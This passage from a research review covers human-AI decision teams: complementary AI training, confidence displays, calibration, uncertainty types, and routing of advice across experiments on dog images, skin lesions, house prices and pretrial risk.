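| Low-confidence | 47% | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

With the standard AI, teams scored 68%, two points more than people alone but five points less than the AI alone. With the complementary AI, teams scored 75%, higher than both people alone and that AI alone, so they achieved complementarity. They beat the standard AI alone by only two points, which could be due to chance. On these figures, letting the standard AI decide every case would have been about as accurate as giving people the complementary AI's advice.

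About 70% of the team's improvement with the complementary AI over the standard one came from the dogs, where the complementary AI was ten points more accurate. The rest came from the objects, although the complementary AI was much less accurate on those.

The experiment had no group without advice, so the figures for people alone come from the pilot, which used different participants and images. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AIs, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. The finding of complementarity does depend on the pilot, but the teams beat the pilot's 66% by nine points, which is probably too much for a difference in images to explain.

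The experiment didn't measure participants' confidence either. The high-confidence and low-confidence rows divide the images by whether predicted agreement was above or below the median. This seems to have separated mostly objects from mostly dogs, since both AIs are about as accurate in the high-confidence row as on objects, and about as accurate in the low-confidence row as on dogs. These two rows therefore add little to the first two.

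The pilot figures in these rows are also puzzling, because 72% and 47% average 59.5%, well below the 66% reported for all images. The numbers would fit if about three quarters of the pilot images had counted as high-confidence, including nearly all the objects and about half the dogs. In that case, people would have been no more accurate on high-confidence dogs than on other dogs, and agreement would only have distinguished dogs from objects.

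### How well did people use the advice?

With the complementary AI, people should have kept their own answers on objects, where they were right 86% of the time and the AI 63%. They should have taken the AI's answers on dogs, where it was right 71% of the time and they were right 46%. Doing this every time would have made overall accuracy about 78%. With the standard AI, people and AI were equally good at objects and the AI was better at dogs, so the best choice for each category would have given about 73%.

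| Images | Standard AI: best choice by region | Standard AI: actual team | Complementary AI: best choice by region | Complementary AI: actual team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 55% | 71% | 64% |
| All | 73% | 68% | 78% | 75% |

Teams with the complementary AI did as well as they could by this standard on objects, so their entire shortfall came from the dogs, where people relied too little on the AI. The AI was right on 71 of every 100 dog images and the teams on only 64, so people must have rejected correct advice on at least seven. They rejected it more often than that if they also corrected some of the AI's mistakes.

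People handled bad advice about objects well. The AI was wrong on 37 of every 100 object images, and people must have answered at least 23 of those correctly to reach 86% accuracy. They may have noticed that the advice was wrong, or they may have ignored it because they could recognize an object such as a golf ball without help. The threshold rule predicts that they ignored it, but the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

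At least two things could explain why people relied too little on the AI when judging dogs. They may have felt surer about the breeds than the pilot's disagreement suggested, as participants in the study by Riedler and colleagues did when they disagreed. Or they may have trusted the AI less after watching it get easy objects wrong.

The results show no sign of the second effect. If people followed advice equally often whether it was right or wrong, they must have followed the complementary AI on about 72% of dog images to score 64%, and the standard AI on about 60% to score 55%. So the complementary AI, which made more mistakes on objects, seems to have influenced people's answers about dogs at least as much as the standard AI did. These estimates are rough because they rely on the pilot's score of 46% for people working alone. People may also have been better at recognising right advice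 from one AI than from the other.

The 78% figure is for a person who treats all dogs alike and all objects alike. Someone who always knew which answer to believe could score higher, about 89% if people and the complementary AI made their mistakes independently within each region.

### The unexpected gain on objects

If everyone had made the best choice by region, switching from the standard AI to the complementary one would have improved accuracy by five points, all of it on dogs. The actual improvement was seven points, about two of them from objects. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some pictures of objects are hard to recognise, and that the complementary AI helped more with those. They tested this by comparing the high-confidence and low-confidence images, but those groups mix objects with dogs, so the comparison can't isolate the hard objects.

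The gain on objects may also be due to chance. The paper marks the difference between 82% and 86% with three stars in its table, meaning p < 0.001, but calls it insignificant in the text. The text appears to be right. With about 572 answers from each group, all treated as independent, the p-value is about 0.06, which means a difference at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two AIs had the same effect. The real p-value is probably higher, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

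The same calculation gives about 0.07 for the high-confidence images and 0.005 for the low-confidence ones, which also have three stars in the table. For all images together, it gives about 0.0002. The complementary AI's overall advantage is therefore well supported. Its advantage on the images that people find hard is also well supported, though less strongly than the stars imply. If the gain on objects were only luck, the overall advantage would be four to five points instead of seven.

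Later work on the same benchmark found a smaller advantage. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) used WoofNette to compare an adaptive system with a standard AI and a complementary AI. Team accuracy was 69.1% with the standard AI and 70.0% with the complementary one. The participants were simulated from the pilot data and assumed to follow the AI less often on hard images if it contradicted them on easy ones. This assumption may explain the small difference, but the real participants in 2024 showed no clear sign of behaving that way.

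## Does telling people how sure the AI is calibrate their trust?

Many AI systems compute a probability along with each answer, and designers can show it to users as a confidence figure. They hope users will then follow advice when the figure is high and question it when the figure is low.

The woman in the earlier dog example knew only the AI's average accuracy, so she followed it on look-alikes and used her own judgment on distinctive breeds, which would give her a score of 75.5%. If the screen showed the AI's real accuracy beside each suggestion (99% for distinctive breeds and 61% for look-alikes), and she knew her own (90% and 70%), she could follow the AI on distinctive breeds, use her own judgment on look-alikes, and score 84.5%.

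This works only if she acts on the figure and is more accurate than the AI on the cases where it is unsure.

### Reliance can follow confidence without raising accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They gained five cents for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and learned the result each time. Half of them also read how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Some saw the AI's prediction, while others had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

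Participants relied on the AI more when its confidence was higher, even when they had to delegate blindly, but their decisions did not become more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that this was because participants also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. Suppose half the cases are clear, and a person and an AI are each right on 90% of the clear cases and 60% of the unclear ones. If the person follows the AI on the clear cases and decides the unclear ones alone, they are right 75% of the time, the same as either would be alone. Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing from routing cases by confidence, for much the same reason.

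Zhang and colleagues also tried giving people knowledge that the AI lacked. Some participants worked with an AI that ignored marital status, and they saw this stated on the screen. But that AI was 83% accurate, compared with 84% for the full version, so the extra fact could not have helped much. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions and could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy.

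Other experiments have found gains in performance. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) cites three by Marusich and colleagues (2024) in which information about uncertainty significantly improved performance. It also cites work by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on language models that expressed uncertainty, and performed better. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a result in which hedged wording lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

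People do not always respond much to an AI's confidence. In the 2026 quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues found that the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether players switched to its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were only slightly surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale).

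An overall accuracy figure may have even less effect. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) scored 37.0% alone and read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 49.8% after seeing its answers, but would probably have scored much higher by accepting every answer. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

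### Percentages and counts in skin-cancer screening

People may find probabilities hard to use, so *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared ways of presenting them. Fifty people without training in skin-cancer diagnosis judged whether each of 15 photographs of skin lesions showed cancer. Three of the photographs did. For each photograph, participants answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and answered again, without being told who was right. The AI was right on 12 of the 15.

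Participants saw one of four displays. The first gave no confidence figure, the second gave the AI's raw probability, and the third gave a calibrated probability, such as 72%. The fourth turned the calibrated figure into counts, showing that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, which scored 80% by itself. Their unaided accuracy ranged from 6% on the hardest image to 90% on the easiest. Without advice they were cautious, calling 59% of the images cancer when only 20% were. The advice reduced false alarms from 321 to 215, but missed cancers rose from 32 to 34. Always following the AI would have been more accurate but would have raised missed cancers to 50, because the AI got one of the three cancer images wrong. In a screening task, those extra misses may outweigh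 the gain in accuracy.

| Display | Disagreements with the AI | Switched to wrong advice | Did switching rise with the AI's confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence figure | 76 | 8 of 18 (44%) | No clear link |
| Raw percentage | 91 | 12 of 24 (50%) | No clear link |
| Calibrated percentage | 105 | 14 of 23 (61%) | No clear link |
| Calibrated counts | 103 | 12 of 21 (57%) | Yes |

Only the people who saw counts switched more often when the AI was more confident. Cao and colleagues attribute this to frequencies being easier to understand than probabilities, although participants who saw counts did not rate their understanding any higher. The counts also exaggerated differences in confidence between images, because the second count is roughly the square of the confidence. When confidence falls from 95% to 60%, that count falls from about 90 to 36. This contrast may have influenced people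 as much as the format did. The result comes from only about a quarter of the 50 participants.

The counts also helped when people had made the same mistake as the AI. Seeing the AI agree raised their confidence by 13 points if they saw no figure and by 10 points if they saw raw percentages, but their confidence fell by 2.5 points if they saw counts.

But none of the displays reduced switching to wrong advice. Across all four, participants switched in 46 of the 86 disagreements where the AI was wrong, or 53.5%. Subtracting these from the 200 switches in all 375 disagreements leaves 154 of 289 where the AI was right, or 53.3%. Participants therefore showed no discrimination at all, and their accuracy rose only because the AI was usually right when they disagreed with it. (The paper's discussion puts switching to wrong advice at 73%. That figure seems to include the 64 answers where people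 had already made the AI's mistake.)

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to the errors that mattered most. Half of the 86 disagreements with wrong advice concerned one image, a cancer that the AI called benign with a raw confidence of 94%. Most participants had recognised it as cancer, and they would have given up a right answer if they had deferred to the AI's high confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong in one in 20 of the cases where it is 95% sure, and users cannot tell which cases those are from the confidence figure alone.

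### An AI that is too sure, or not sure enough

Stated confidence is often wrong on average as well. In the skin-cancer experiment, the AI's raw confidence averaged 88%, but it was right on 80% of the images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such errors in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was always 70% accurate but stated an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%.

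| AI's average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | People who noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

People adopted more advice when the AI stated more confidence, and they benefited most when that confidence was calibrated. Few noticed when it was miscalibrated, and questionnaire ratings of trust hardly differed among the three AIs.

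In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But participants responded by trusting the AI less in general, even though someone who knows an AI overstates its confidence by about ten points can, in principle, subtract ten and lose little. Those with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, so the warning did not significantly improve their results.

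Vodrahalli and colleagues, however, found in 2022 that exaggerated confidence can help. Using answers from 246 people, they built a model of how someone responds to advice: the person first decides whether to move the slider, which happened about half the time, and then how far. They then searched for the change in stated confidence that would help these simulated people most. If *p* is the honest confidence and *L* is its log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the new figure is

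shown confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(α*L* + β))).

The number α stretches differences in confidence, and β raises the lowest confidence people see. When both are 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer stays the same, and stronger advice still looks stronger than weaker advice.

The researchers tested their fitted version on 50 Americans for each of four tasks, and it improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among 100 people in the UK, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on photographs of cities. The improvement across both countries is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

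Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped because the advice was much more accurate than the people receiving it. The advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, while participants in the earlier data had scored 64% to 73% before seeing it. Most people moved too little towards the advice, so pushing them further usually improved their answers. The gains were largest on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate.

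This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found. In their experiment, the overconfident AI also led people to adopt more advice, but the extra advice did more harm than good. So whether exaggeration helps depends on whether the extra advice people adopt is mostly right. It may also depend on people not discovering the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, and the second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that people who discover an exaggeration start to distrust the AI's good advice too. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say that it isn't ready for practical use.

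*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) measured a different outcome from Li and colleagues, though its title seems to contradict them. It tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities could improve people's own confidence judgments once the AI was gone. Three hundred novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each showed a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells with feedback, then 100 more with an AI's answer after each one, and finally 180 with neither.

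The AI was about 94% accurate and came in three versions. The first showed the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. The second showed calibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the cells. The third showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious version of the AI improved people's calibration. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 25 percentage points to 20 (the mean squared gap fell from 0.063 to about 0.041). At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of their answers were at the extremes. The calibrated AI gave extreme answers even more often because its accuracy justified them, so it didn't show participants a level of doubt that suited their own ability.

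Participants who saw the cautious version became less certain overall, but they didn't learn which cells deserved more doubt, and their discrimination improved no more than that of the other groups. The researchers contrast their finding that understated AI confidence can improve the judgments people later make without the AI with the 2022 finding that overstated confidence can improve decisions made with it. They did not test whether better calibrated people then used AI advice better.

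### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

An AI's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Two houses with the same recorded features may sell at different prices, and this variation, called aleatoric uncertainty, would remain even with more examples of the same kind. The AI's training data may also include few houses like the one in question. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more examples would reduce.

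The reason for the AI's uncertainty could matter for reliance. If house prices vary at random, a person cannot predict them any better than the AI, so has no reason to overrule it. If the AI lacks examples, a local estate agent may predict better. The distinction isn't perfect, because variation that looks random in the AI's data may come from something missing from the data that the agent can see, such as a damp wall.

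Holstein and colleagues tested whether people treat the two kinds differently. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated house prices, saw an AI's price range, and could then revise their estimates. A tutorial explained the uncertainty as coming either from the data or from the AI's limited knowledge. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

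If someone first says $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. When the AI gave an interval, the researchers used its midpoint as the AI's estimate.

People gave advice less weight as the interval widened, whichever explanation they had read. The decline was somewhat steeper when the explanation was lack of knowledge. The paper's conclusion presents this difference as a finding, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). People also moved less towards the midpoint when their first estimate fell inside the interval. A wide interval is more likely to include that estimate, so a very uncertain AI can seem to confirm what someone already thinks.

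The second experiment, with another 80 people, gave everyone a price range. Half of them also saw separate ratings of the two kinds of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance was similar in both groups (0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 without). Among those who saw the ratings, it fell from 0.88 when both kinds were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, people ignored the advice completely in more than half of their answers. Reliance again did not differ significantly between the two kinds of uncertainty.

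Treating them alike was reasonable in the first experiment, because the researchers had simulated advice whose error grew with the width of the interval, regardless of the label, and participants had no local knowledge to add. Neither experiment tested whether relying on the advice made people's estimates more accurate. Experts who know something the AI doesn't might still benefit from the distinction. Researchers have studied disclosing algorithmic uncertainty to professionals in a field experiment on admissions.

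### Comparing the AI's chances with the person's

People who are shown an AI's confidence still have to judge their own chance of being right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to estimate that chance as well. An AI that is 60% sure is worth following if the person would be right half the time, but an AI that is 80% sure is not worth following if the person would be right 90% of the time.

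They used the same kind of income prediction as Zhang and colleagues, with five facts about each person. Participants first made 20 predictions alone. A program turned these into simple rules, such as predicting a high income for people over 30 with more than 13 years of education, and participants corrected any rules that did not match their thinking. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar people in the census data and checked how often the participant's rules gave the right answer for them. It gave closer matches more weight:

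weight = 2 ÷ (2 + distance)

estimated chance of being right = average of [weight × result + (1 − weight) × 0.5].

The result is 1 if the rules give the right answer and 0 if they don't. If the rules are right for eight of ten people who match the new case exactly, the estimate is 80%. If all ten are instead at a distance of 2 from the new case, the estimate drops to 65%, because less similar cases are weaker evidence.

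In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with actual accuracy (0.48). When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, comparing the two estimates picked the right one 76.4% of the time. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% picked correctly 66.7% of the time.

The main experiment compared five conditions, with 289 people in the final analysis. One design showed participants the estimated chances that they and the AI were right. Another made them answer before seeing the AI's advice, but only when their estimated chance was higher than the AI's. The last design hid the AI's answer in those cases and showed only an explanation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

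| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates shown | 75.8% |
| Own answer first where the person was likely to be better | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden where the person was likely to be better | 75.4% |

Showing only the AI's confidence again did not raise accuracy. All three designs that used both estimates led to higher accuracy than people or the AI achieved alone. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, the improvement was significant at the 0.05 level for the design that asked for an answer first (p = 0.027) but not for the other two (p = 0.078 for each).

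The improvement came from people following wrong advice less often. They followed right advice about as often as before, and the researchers suggest there was little room for improvement there because people working alone already got about 80% of those cases right. Hiding the AI's answer when the estimate favoured the participants also made them miss some correct suggestions.

The method needs 20 unaided decisions and a set of corrected rules from each person before it can help. That effort may be worthwhile for someone who makes similar decisions every day. The method would be harder to use where people judge by intuition, as many do with photographs, because they may not be able to state their rules.

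### Calibrating people's self-confidence

Ma and colleagues estimated people's accuracy from rules because self-reported confidence had shown no significant relationship with accuracy in a small preliminary study. A year later, some of the same researchers tried to improve the calibration of self-confidence directly (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024, *Are You Really Sure?*). They measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. For example, if someone gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70% right, and gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and the average is 10 points.

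In the first experiment, people made more errors with AI advice when their self-confidence did not match whether they were right. Overconfident people can dismiss correct advice, and underconfident people can give in to wrong advice. The second experiment tested three remedies without an AI: considering why the opposite answer might be right, treating the answer as a bet, and receiving feedback on how well confidence had matched accuracy. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback improved calibration. Participants found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less.

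In the third experiment, where people again worked with an AI, calibrating their self-confidence reduced underreliance and improved their performance, but it did not reduce overreliance. This would make sense if most participants had started out overconfident. Making them less sure of themselves would lead them to accept more advice, which helps when the advice is right but not when it is wrong.

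People's confidence in their own answers, even when calibrated, helps them choose which answers to give up only if it varies from case to case. The cautious AI of November 2026 mainly lowered certainty overall.

### Describing where the AI fails

Designers can also tell people how the AI performs on particular kinds of cases, as Cabrera and colleagues proposed in 2023 with "behavior descriptions". According to Ma and colleagues' 2024 paper, these descriptions helped people recognise the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate.

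A description of an AI's common mistakes can cover errors that a confidence figure misses. For example, if an AI often labels a certain type of melanoma benign with high confidence, a sentence about that type would alert people to the problem when the confidence figure would not. A description also helps people use their own knowledge. A breeder who is told that an AI confuses huskies with malamutes knows to check the features that separate them, which "61% confident" would not suggest.

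Mozannar and colleagues trained people before they used the AI by having them work out for themselves where it makes errors. According to a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues, people solved selected examples and then wrote a rule describing the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. Writing a rule makes people state what they think they have learned, so a trainer can compare it with the AI's record.

Finding these regions takes many cases with known answers, and the user has to recognise when a new case belongs to one. The user still needs to know how accurate they are themselves. The loan officer in the earlier example could reach 85% accuracy by following the AI only on new firms, but a warning that the AI is right on just 70% of established firms would not help an officer who is right on 60% of them.

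People's knowledge of an AI's weak regions can also go out of date when developers update the AI. Even if the new version is more accurate overall, people may keep deciding when to trust it based on where the old version was right or wrong (Bansal and colleagues, 2019, cited by Zhang and colleagues).

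## Can the AI's advice be fitted to where people are weak?

Mahmood and colleagues changed an AI's training so that it made fewer mistakes on images people were likely to be unsure about. Other researchers have built fuller models of how people respond to advice and used them to train AIs. Others have left the AI unchanged and chosen which cases it advises on.

### Accuracy where people accept the advice

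Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argued that an AI can become a better adviser while becoming less accurate overall. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. A right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case alone costs λ points of effort. The person is right with the same probability, *a*, on every case, takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, and chooses whichever option has the higher expected payoff. That person accepts the AI's answer when

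AI's confidence ≥ *a* − λ ÷ (1 + β).

If the person is always right when working alone but loses 0.5 points for the effort, and a mistake loses one point, then the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 75% confidence. The person ignores any answer below that, so the AI's accuracy on those cases makes no difference. Training can therefore give up accuracy on those cases to get more answers right above the threshold.

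The WoofNette weights follow the same logic, except that the person's confidence determines whose answer counts. Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every case, so their model contains no human weak spots. It can therefore fit an AI to the cases where people will accept its advice, but not to those where they most need it.

The researchers tested the idea on records about lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths, using calculated decisions instead of decisions by real people. They trained two types of AI on each of the four datasets. Their measure of expected team payoff rose in six of the eight comparisons, but the payoff from the actual decisions fell in all eight.

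The way they calculated expected payoff probably explains much of this. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of the cases where it is 80% sure. Accepting its answers earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, more than the 0.5 points a perfect person earns working alone. But under the training measure, an accepted answer earns only 0.6 points when it is right and loses 0.6 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36, so good advice looks worse than none. On the credit-risk data, training made the simpler AI unsure about everything, so the person would always work alone. The training measure rose from 0.487 to 0.500, while the actual payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.500.

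Bansal and colleagues noticed the mismatch and called for experiments with people. A later experiment, WoofNette (2024), tested a related method with people and had better results.

### A model in which disagreement lowers reliance

Amin and colleagues built their 2026 model on the finding that people judge an AI by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. It has three steps:

1. On cases where people's self-confidence is above their threshold, they keep their own answer.
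2. On the other cases, they follow the AI with probability *r* and otherwise keep their own answer.
3. The probability *r* equals the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with them.

Suppose a person is right on 60% of the cases they are unsure about, and the AI is right on 80% of them. If the AI disagrees with the person on 10% of the cases they are confident about, the person follows it on 90% of the unsure ones and gets 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% of those right. If it disagrees on 40% of the confident cases, the person follows it on only 60% of the unsure ones and gets 72% right. In this model, people can't tell right advice from wrong, so they follow both equally often.

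Over all cases, the formula is

team loss = person's loss on confident cases + AI's loss on unsure cases + (person's loss on unsure cases − AI's loss on unsure cases) × disagreement on confident cases.

Each loss here is a share of all cases, while disagreement is a share of confident cases only. If half of all cases are confident ones and the person gets 90% of those right, 10% disagreement gives a loss of 5% + 10% + (20% − 10%) × 10% = 16%, so the team is 84% accurate. With 40% disagreement, it is 81% accurate.

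The formula includes how often the AI agrees with the person on confident cases, but not how accurate it is on them. An AI that corrects someone's confident mistakes therefore doesn't improve the team's accuracy on those cases, and it makes the person rely on it less when they are unsure. In the example, a perfect AI would disagree with the person on the 10% of confident cases that the person gets wrong. An AI that repeated all those mistakes but was equally accurate on unsure cases would never disagree with the person on confident cases, and it would produce a more accurate team.

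### Agreement against correction

Amin and colleagues conclude that no single AI can be the best possible at both agreeing with people and correcting them. They support this with a theorem about how much the AI's loss on unsure cases rises for each unit that disagreement falls. This ratio grows without limit as training approaches the AI that agrees with people best.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions and a simple kind of AI, logistic regression. It assumes that the two goals would move the AI's settings in opposite directions. It also assumes that, once the right answer is known, a person's mistake on a confident case doesn't help predict whether the AI will make one too.

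Near the point of best agreement, almost no agreement is left to gain, so any sacrifice is large relative to the gain. The ratio of sacrifice to gain therefore grows without limit, which is less serious than it sounds and would also happen with most pairs of conflicting goals.

By the team-loss formula, in the example with 10% disagreement, one extra point of AI accuracy on unsure cases raises the team's accuracy on those cases by 0.9 points, while one extra point of disagreement lowers it by 0.2 points. Correcting people is therefore worthwhile unless it adds more than 4.5 points of disagreement for each point of AI accuracy gained. If the AI is hardly better than the person on unsure cases, disagreement matters even less, because little is lost when the person ignores the AI.

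The conflict also depends on how much one AI can learn. An AI that learned both kinds of case well would agree with people wherever they were right and could still correct them where they were confused. The conflict would remain only where people were confident but wrong.

### Two specialists

Amin and colleagues propose training two AIs instead of one. The aligned AI learns to predict people's own answers, with most weight on cases where they are sure. The complementary AI learns the right answers, with most weight on cases where people are unsure. Ideally, the system would show people the aligned AI's advice when they are sure and the complementary AI's advice when they are unsure.

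Fitting the advice to where people are weak would require knowing how sure the person is. The researchers instead use a rule they call the Rational Routing Shortcut, which shows the advice of whichever AI is more confident. They prove that a team using this rule is at most a small amount, ε, less accurate than one using the ideal rule.

The proof depends largely on two conditions. On every confident case, the aligned AI must be at least as confident as the complementary one, which rules out a wrong choice there. On unsure cases where the aligned AI is more confident, its chance of being right must be at most ε lower than the complementary AI's, so a wrong choice does little harm. Amin and colleagues also require both AIs' confidence to be accurate to within ε, but note that the proof doesn't use this condition.

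Another theorem gives a minimum for how much two AIs gain over one. The gain is larger when people are more reliable on confident cases, when the two AIs differ more, and when the two kinds of case are about equally common. The proof assumes that each AI's loss has a single lowest point and rises steadily in every direction from it. The team loss doesn't have this shape, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the AI. The theorem is therefore only a guide to what teams would gain. In simulations with invented college applicants, the gains followed the predicted pattern. They shrank but didn't disappear when the system sometimes put an applicant in the wrong group.

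### Results on WoofNette

For a more realistic test, Amin and colleagues simulated people's answers to the WoofNette images from the mistakes people made in the pilot study. They drew each simulated person's confidence threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8 and applied the reliance model. As in the original experiment, they stopped training each AI at about human accuracy.

| Adviser | AI alone | Team |
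|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% |
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned AI | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary AI | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single AI trained on the team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive pair, told the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive pair, more confident AI advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report gains for the adaptive pair of up to 9% over the standard AI and 6% over the single AI trained on the team loss. These are relative gains, equal to 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points. Taking agreement into account in a single AI raised team scores by only 0.9 points over the complementary AI, which ignores agreement. People did worse with the aligned AI than alone, because its advice on easy images led them to rely on it and its advice on hard images then misled them.

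### Where the gain came from

The test assumes that people behave as the model describes. The 2024 experiment with real participants allows a rough check, if we treat objects as cases where people are confident and dogs as cases where they are unsure. People alone and the standard AI were each right on 86% of objects, and the complementary AI was right on 63%. If their mistakes were independent, people would have agreed with the standard AI on about 74% of objects and with the complementary AI on about 54%.

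According to the model, participants should then have followed the complementary AI on about 54% of dog images and the other AI on about 74%. Their actual scores suggest they followed the complementary AI more often, so the only data from real people on these images do not support the model's prediction. Each participant saw only 18 images, however, so distrust may not have had time to develop, and people who use an AI for months might behave more as the model predicts.

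The adaptive pair was also much more accurate than the AIs in the comparison. It scored 82.6% by itself, 7.5 points more than the team it advised, so the simulated people would have done better to accept all its advice. Amin and colleagues limited each specialist to about human accuracy but did not limit the pair. Two weak specialists can make a strong pair if they are good at different things. For example, if one were right on 95% of objects and 28% of dogs, and the other on 52% of objects and 70% of dogs, each would score about 61%, but a system that always used the better specialist for each category would score 82.5%.

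A fair test of fitting advice to people's weaknesses would compare the adaptive pair with an ordinary AI of the same accuracy. The standard AI in 2024 was right on 86% of objects and 61% of dogs, so an AI ten points better on both would be about as accurate as the pair. Under the same reliance model and simplifications, people would agree with this AI on about 83% of objects and follow it on about 83% of dogs. The team would then score about 76%, slightly more than with the adaptive pair. Greater accuracy could therefore explain the pair's whole advantage.

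Training an AI to repeat people's confident answers may also do harm that the model leaves out. In the model, people keep those answers whatever the AI suggests, so agreeing with a mistake does no harm. But in the skin-cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, people became surer of a mistake when the AI agreed with it without showing a confidence figure. Someone who is surer of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to check it or ask a colleague.

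### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, kept an existing algorithm and trained a second program to decide when people should see the algorithm's answers. In their experiment, 1,096 online workers each reviewed 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each one, if released before trial, would commit a crime or miss a court date. Participants gave their own estimate first and could revise it if the program then showed them the algorithm's estimate.

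The program was trained on 6,250 estimates by 250 people in an earlier study. It used the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate to predict whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the actual outcome. Other participants received advice on no cases, all cases, a random selection of cases, or only the cases where the algorithm's estimate was in fact closer.

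The researchers measured the error of each estimate as its distance from the outcome, which was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the error squared. The last column of the table covers cases where the person's first estimate differed from the advice.

| When advice appeared | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice adopted exactly |
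|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72.3% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | – |

People advised by the program saw advice on only 37% of cases, but did better than people who always saw it. They also beat the algorithm on the linear score but not on the quadratic one, and Noti and Chen describe their performance as on a par with the algorithm's.

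The linear score is a poor basis for that comparison. About 33% of the defendants violated their terms, so someone who answered "0%" every time would get a linear score of about 0.67, higher than any group's score in the table. The quadratic score gives people a reason to report their honest estimate, and on that score the team did not reach complementarity.

The program may have benefited from the same imbalance. Most defendants did not violate their terms, so the lower of two estimates is usually closer to the outcome. The program could have done well by showing the algorithm's estimate mainly when it was lower than the person's. The errors fit this explanation. Compared with people who always saw advice, those advised by the program rated fewer defendants who did not violate their terms as high-risk (22.9% versus 38.0%), but they rated more defendants who did as low-risk (51.4% versus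 41.8%).

### Does scarce advice carry more weight?

People who saw advice only some of the time adopted it more than twice as often as those who always saw it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. They also found evidence for it in the group shown advice at random, where people who happened to receive less advice adopted it more often (a correlation of −0.23).

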